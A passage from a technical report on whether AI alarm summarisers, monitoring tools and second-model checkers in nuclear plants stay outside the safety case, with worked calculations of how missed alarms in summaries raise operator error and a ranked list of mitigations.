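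Researchers could also learn more about language models in general than they could about conventional programs. Estimating how difficult a demand is, in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, requires many programs that do the same job. Littlewood and colleagues thought ordinary safety software was unlikely to have that many versions outside experiments, but hundreds of candidate language models already exist. Researchers could run fifty of them on the same simulated leaks and count how many fail on each one. This would identify the leaks that nearly every model fails on, where a second model deserves no credit.

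The same fifty models would form 1,225 pairs. If almost all pairs of similar ability shared fewer than half of their failures on plant events, an owner who started from that result might need fewer tests to support a modest claim. The models would not be a random sample, since some build on others, and a new release might behave differently. Researchers would have to repeat the exercise over several generations of models to learn whether the joint failure rates are stable. If the rates are not stable, the owner has to measure the pair again whenever either supplier updates its model.

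## Whether monitoring and summarisation stay outside the safety case

An owner can leave an AI tool out of the safety case and still come to depend on it. Suppose the safety case credits operators with closing a valve after a certain alarm, and assumes that they fail to do so one time in a hundred. The owner then installs a tool that summarises alarms, and leaves the safety case unchanged because it doesn't credit the tool. If operators begin to read the summary instead of the alarm list, the one-in-a-hundred figure will depend on how reliably the summary reports that alarm.

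If an uncredited tool makes a credited operator less reliable, none of the three views on model diversity works as intended. The problem is not limited to Hildebrandt's rule, which lists summarisation as a utility function.

An obvious test is whether operators can manage without the tool. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Degradation and Recovery* requires that operators can always perform every credited action without AI. This is sensible, but it protects only against a tool that stops working, not against one that leaves the key alarm out of a normal-looking summary. The same entry says the hardest failure to detect is an agent that keeps producing output as its quality declines.

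### Alarms, extra watches and trend reports

The nuclear industry has studied machine learning for monitoring for decades. IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency, lists equipment-condition monitoring, fault diagnosis and maintenance planning among the classic uses. The word "monitoring" says little about safety, because an owner could use the same model of a coolant pump's vibration in three ways:

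- *An alarm on which the safety case relies.* The model sounds an alarm, and the safety case assumes that operators will then stop the pump. The model performs a credited function, whatever the owner calls it.
- *An extra watch beside qualified alarms.* A qualified alarm is one that the owner has tested and documented to the standard its safety role requires. The pump keeps its conventional vibration alarm, the safety case relies only on that alarm, and the model may give an earlier warning.
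- *Trend reports.* Engineers receive a monthly account of how the vibration is changing and use it to plan maintenance.

Additional AI monitoring stays outside the safety case only while people treat the conventional equipment as they did before. If operators cut manual vibration readings from every hour to every four hours because a model monitors vibration, the plant relies on the model for the three readings they skip. Distrust of the model can also do harm. Adelard warns that operators may come to ignore an AI sensor that gives many false alarms, even when an alarm is genuine. Operators who have dismissed dozens of AI vibration warnings might also respond more slowly to the conventional alarm.

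CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest classifying a software tool by whether it can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether people can verify its output by other means. The same tests also work for monitoring. A trend report can miss a fault, but the next inspection will probably find it, so the report needs little protection as long as the inspection takes place.

The regulators' example of AI-reduced turbine maintenance shows how an AI with no connection to the protection system can still make an accident more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the protection system fails on one demand in ten thousand, and that reduced maintenance raises the frequency of turbine trips from one every two years to one a year. If each trip places a demand on the protection system, it will fail when needed about once in ten thousand years instead of once in twenty thousand. The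 accident becomes twice as likely, even though the protection system is still as reliable as the safety case claims.

The safety case must also assume a rate of turbine trips, and the maintenance tool can make that assumption false. At one trip every two years, engineers monitoring the trip rate could take a decade to notice that it has doubled. It is safer for them to justify each reduction in maintenance before it takes effect. A second AI model could help them find bad recommendations, but it would not replace that justification.

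Even an AI tool that only writes logs or diagnostic reports can have this kind of indirect effect. Adelard notes that such a tool may be unable to shut anything down, but operators still interpret its output and act on their conclusions. Operators therefore need to know that an AI produced it.

### Retrieving documents and summarising them

Adelard considers it relatively straightforward to justify a tool that only retrieves documents from a database, and substantially harder to justify one that processes or summarises them. A retrieval tool returns the original text, so a reader who gets the wrong procedure can notice the mistake from its title. A summary leaves material out, and Adelard warns that an omission of critical information can be much harder to identify than a false statement. An operator can check a false statement that a valve is open against the valve's indicator, but nothing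 prompts the operator to look if the summary doesn't mention the valve.

The distinction is one of degree, because a search that returns four of five relevant reports also omits one. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of medical uses, adds that tools which retrieve documents before answering have distinct failures when those documents are incomplete, outdated or irrelevant.

How much an omission matters depends on what the summary is for. A weekly summary of finished maintenance jobs, written for a planning meeting, covers *routine records*. If it omits a job, somebody may order the same work twice. Summarisation remains a utility function here as long as nobody uses the summary to decide whether equipment is fit for service.

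Summarising alarms to inform a decision, as the control room's alarm summariser does, is an advisory function even though the summary recommends nothing.

Summaries of another AI's output are easy to overlook. Hildebrandt describes workrooms where a coordinating agent summarises what specialist agents have written and may omit a minority objection. Suppose the action checker objects to 90 of 100 wrong actions, and a summariser drops one objection in twenty. Operators then see an average of 85.5 objections, and the average number of wrong actions that reach them without an objection rises from 10 to 14.5, a 45 percent increase.

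Running the checker on a different model from the adviser would not prevent this, because the objection is lost after the checker raises it. The NRC's interconnection condition would require the summariser to get the same scrutiny as the checker. It would be easier to display every objection in full next to the summary, so that the summariser cannot remove it.

### How often language models leave things out

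Research on AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, provides useful measurements of omissions. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. A language model proposed possible errors, and two models from different families tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this check in 31.3 percent of the notes, and 15.4 percent contained an omission. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

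These rates depend heavily on what the reviewers count as an error. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict instruction with a lenient one, with the same model and evidence, the reviewer confirmed 79.0 percent of proposed errors, up from 9.3 percent. Omissions made up 23 percent of their confirmed errors, compared with 54 to 86 percent in earlier audits by human reviewers. The closest comparison is a study in which physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18 percent.

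Rates per sentence look much lower. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences. The study found rates of 1.47 percent for invented content and 3.45 percent for omissions. The omission rate is the share of sentences in the consultation transcript that were left out, so a 100-sentence transcript would lose three or four. Many of these omissions are harmless. An owner comparing two products should check that both suppliers calculate their rates in the same way.

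Some evidence is more favourable to AI. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found omissions and invented content in summaries of 100 emergency visits, but the average error had a low potential for harm. It tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are now old models. People also leave things out. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters preferred the AI's summary to the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because the AI omitted fewer important details. The right comparison for a plant is therefore what the crew would notice without the tool, rather than a perfect summary.

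None of these rates applies directly to alarms. An alarm list has a fixed format and a known set of possible entries, which should make it easier to summarise than a conversation. But an accident can produce a combination of alarms that no model has processed before. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that the number of errors varied considerably between products, so an owner has to test the tool the plant will use.

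### Why a reviewer may not notice

One remedy is to have another model check each summary. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using 500 pairs of clinical notes, each made up of a sound note and a copy with one error. They removed a fact in 298 of the copies and added or altered one in the other 202. They asked models to judge the notes against the transcript, using eight versions of the task. The team works for a company that evaluates AI systems, but it has released the notes, instructions and judgements.

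The judges gave the flawed note a lower score in 79 to 94 percent of pairs where a fact was added or altered, with ties counted as half. For omissions the range was 50 to 63 percent, where 50 percent is chance. When a judge was given only one note, as it would be in practice, none of the eight versions could usefully separate notes with omissions from sound ones. Better wording and repeated votes made the judges more or less strict overall, but no better at telling the two apart.

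The likely reason, according to Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, is that an omission leaves no text in the summary for a checker to inspect. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same weakness outside medicine. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, reviewed lists of acceptable answers and caught 70.6 percent of the entries that did not belong but only 10.0 percent of those that were missing. A model ten times larger narrowed the gap only by proposing many wrong additions.

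Using a different supplier's model does not solve this problem. Fox and colleagues repeated two of their tests with a judge from the Gemini family instead of the GPT family. It correctly ranked about 95 percent of the pairs with added or altered facts, but only 55 percent of the pairs with omissions in one test and 68 percent in the other. In one of the tests, it caught about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms, so the choice of model matters to some extent. The Gemini judge was also allowed to reason before answering, which may explain part of the difference.

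Changing the task helped more, though the model still missed most omissions. Fox and colleagues had it first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6 percent of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of sound notes. Another caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent.

Alarm summaries have an advantage here because the alarm system already supplies the list of facts. Each alarm has an identifier and usually a priority, so a short conventional program could check that every active high-priority alarm appears in the summary and add any that are missing. It would not identify a low-priority alarm as the vital clue, but for the alarms on its list it would do better than any of the language models in these experiments.

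People do not seem to be especially bad at finding omissions, as the models are, but they are not good at it either. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the false statements. The omissions were no harder to spot, which complicates Adelard's warning, but the result is not reassuring because the physicians missed most errors of both kinds. Reviewing a message also differs from running a reactor, where operators can check the AI against alarms and gauges.

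Adelard gives several reasons why people rely too much on AI. They may assume that it works equally well in all situations, or that it has considered everything they can see. They may doubt their own ability at a complex task. They may also have learned to trust it on easy cases, or when it performed better. Hildebrandt describes a related process, "authority drift", in which people begin to treat a useful agent as an authority on matters outside its scope. These mechanisms are plausible, but neither source measures how strongly they affect control-room crews.

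### What one missing alarm does to the operator's reliability

The effect on the safety case can be calculated for the valve example. Suppose that operators miss the needed action 1 percent of the time when the summary is sound, which is also the figure in the safety case. In 2 percent of events, the summary omits the key alarm. If operators still look at the alarm list, they may notice the problem anyway, and miss the action in only 10 percent of these events. The total is

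0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0118

or 1.18 percent. If they have come to rely on the summary, they might miss the action in 50 percent of these events:

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.0198

The operators now fail 1.98 percent of the time, about double the rate that the safety case credits. Only the crew's habits have changed. The summariser makes as many mistakes as before, so a supplier's test of the tool could not reveal the increase.

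A clear summary could also help operators act correctly more often. In the first case, the tool improves on the safety case's figure if operators miss fewer than about 0.82 percent of events with sound summaries, which seems achievable. In the second case, omissions alone cause failures in 1 percent of all events, so even operators who never made a mistake with a sound summary would only match the 1 percent that the safety case assumed without the tool.

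The average omission rate may also be misleading. A summariser could be nearly perfect on ordinary days but omit the key alarm in one out of five unusual events. If the valve action is needed mainly in unusual events, the calculation should use an omission rate of 20 percent instead of 2 percent, and operators who rely on the summary would miss the action 10.8 percent of the time.

These calculations need a figure for how operators behave when the summary is wrong. Human reliability methods start from a basic error probability and adjust it for working conditions. In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) say that conditions such as workload, event complexity and time pressure change from moment to moment, and criticise older methods for using fixed multipliers. Analysts could treat a summary that lacks an alarm as another such condition, but they would need data to choose the multiplier.

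This number is much easier to measure than the rate at which two models fail together. Engineers can deliberately remove the key alarm from the summary and watch what crews do on a simulator. Twenty such trials should produce about two missed actions at the lower level of reliance and ten at the higher one, a difference usually large enough to tell the two levels apart. Crews on a simulator expect trouble and may check more carefully than usual, so the trials probably understate their reliance on the summary.

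### How much independence the check needs

The same calculation can supply the scale that Hildebrandt's middle tier lacks. The owner asks how much reliability the credited barrier loses if the tool and its check fail together. Here the barrier is the operator, the tool is the summariser, and the check is whatever might restore the missing alarm before the operator acts. Write *h* for the operator's miss rate with a sound summary, *r* for the miss rate when the key alarm is missing, *q* for the chance that the summariser omits it, and *m* for the share of those omissions that the check also misses. The operator's total miss rate is then

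*h* + *q* × *m* × (*r* − *h*)

provided that operators do as well with a corrected summary as with a sound one. The second part of the formula is the loss. Independence between the tool and its check matters because it lowers *m*.

| Share of omissions that the check misses | Operators still read the alarm list (*r* = 10 percent) | Operators rely on the summary (*r* = 50 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent (no check) | 1.18 percent | 1.98 percent |
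| 63 percent | 1.11 percent | 1.62 percent |
| 20 percent | 1.04 percent | 1.20 percent |

Suppose the plant could tolerate a miss rate of 1.2 percent. The summariser would need no check if operators still read the alarm list, but if they rely on the summary, the check has to catch about 80 percent of the omissions. The better of the two fact-listing methods in the clinical experiment caught 37 percent, which corresponds to the middle row. A second model that did no better on alarms would not be enough, and the owner would gain more by getting operators to read the alarm list again.

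What the plant can tolerate depends on how often the action is needed and on what else stands between a missed action and harm. Suppose operators need to close the valve only during the coolant leak from the earlier risk calculation, with its frequency of 0.001 per year and a 0.005 chance of core damage if the crew fails. Reliance on an unchecked summary raises their miss rate by 0.98 percentage points. This adds

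0.001 × 0.0098 × 0.005 = 0.000000049 per year

to the frequency of core damage, or about a twentieth of the one in a million at which the NRC considers a digital common-cause failure significant. A second model would be hard to justify. Without the automatic systems, the addition would be about ten in a million, ten times the NRC's figure. The same summariser, with the same omission rate and the same crew, would then need a strong and independent check.

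### Five measures in order of cost

An owner can start with the cheapest measure and add the next only while the remaining loss is too large. The order is approximate because costs vary between plants.

1. *Links to source data.* Each statement in the summary links to the record behind it and gives the time of the reading. The owner can stop here if people will notice an omission before it does harm, as with the weekly list of maintenance jobs.
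2. *Qualified alarms displayed outside the AI path.* The important alarms stay on a conventional display that the AI cannot filter, reorder or hide. This is enough if simulator trials confirm that crews still read the display when the summary appears complete.
3. *Separate context.* The summariser works from the plant's data and does not see the other agents' conversations. The owner can stop here if engineers rerun the failed cases in a fresh session, most of the omissions disappear, and the plant can tolerate the rest.
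4. *Sampled review by another model.* A different foundation model examines a share of the summaries after use. This suits functions where a single omission is tolerable but a rising rate of omissions would not be.
5. *Full model heterogeneity.* A different foundation model checks every summary in time for the operator to act on the result. It is enough only if tests on the plant's own events bring the loss within the tolerable range.

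Links to sources are good protection against false statements. *RADIANT-LLM* (Ndum, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that answers questions about nuclear engineering documents and cites the document, page and figure for its answers. On design guidance for spent-fuel storage, the prototype invented much less than general-purpose chatbots did. But links can only support statements that are in the summary, so they don't reveal an alarm that the summariser left out. Following links also takes time, so operators in a hurry may not open them, and *Large language models in healthcare* notes that checking can cancel out the time that AI saves.

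The conventional alarm display is the most valuable of the five for the alarm summariser, because it protects against omissions and shares no cause of failure with any language model. Most plants already have one, so keeping it mainly requires space and training so that crews continue to use it. The short program that adds missing high-priority alarms to the summary also belongs at this level.

If the adviser has settled on the wrong explanation of a leak, a summariser that reads its messages could omit the alarms that do not fit that explanation. Giving the summariser a separate context prevents this cause of omission without a second model.

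Sampled review measures how well the tool performs but doesn't protect any individual decision. The results can also be misleading unless the owner knows how good the reviewer is. Suppose engineers sample 1,000 summaries, 20 of which have omissions, and the reviewer performs like the more cautious of the fact-listing methods. It would find about 5 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 26 sound summaries. An engineer who checked only the flagged summaries would confirm those 5 and estimate the omission rate at 0.5 percent instead of 2 percent. The owner can correct for this by deliberately removing alarms from some summaries and counting how many of these omissions the reviewer finds.

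Such reviews can be inexpensive. *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) describes a program that learned from clinicians' old summaries which facts they considered worth including, and then looks for those facts in an AI-written summary. Each check took 18 to 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents. That is fast enough to review a shift report but slow during a burst of alarms. A plant would also need its own archive of good summaries written by people.

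At the top of the list, the second model should select the most important alarms from the original alarm list without seeing the first model's summary. It should not read the summary and look for gaps, because the judges did so badly at that task. A simple program can then show the operator any selected alarms that the summary lacks. If the loss is still too large, the owner should not let operators base that decision on a summary.

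### When a change in use should reopen the classification

An owner classifies a tool for a particular use, and the classification can become wrong without any change to the software. The following changes should lead the owner to assess the tool again:

- *The output begins to inform a different decision.* Engineers who read trend reports out of interest start to cancel inspections on the strength of them, or a search tool moves into the control room, as in Bye's example.
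- *The alternative becomes harder to use.* A new display puts the full alarm list behind a menu, operators take manual readings less often, or the owner reduces the crew because the summaries save time.
- *Procedures or training assume the tool.* An instruction to "consult the alarm summary" makes the summary part of the credited action, even if the safety case never mentions it.
- *Another tool starts to use the output.* The procedure adviser reads the summary instead of the alarms, so an omission now affects both.
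- *The model or the plant changes.* Even without an update, Adelard warns, an AI tool can become less accurate as sensors age or the plant runs differently, because its inputs no longer resemble the data behind it.
- *Different models become one.* *Degradation and Recovery* lists a fallback mode in which all the agents run on a single model after a failure. An owner who justified a function by its independent check can't rely on that argument in this mode.

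Change control would normally catch a new model version or data connection, because somebody has to install it, but it is less likely to catch a crew that has gradually stopped reading the alarm list. Some signs of this are easy to record, such as how often operators open the links or call up the full list before they act. A more direct test is to repeat the simulator trials with a missing alarm, perhaps once a year. If crews that missed two actions in twenty now miss six, the miss rate has probably risen from 10 percent to something like 30 percent, and the owner should recalculate the loss with the new figure.
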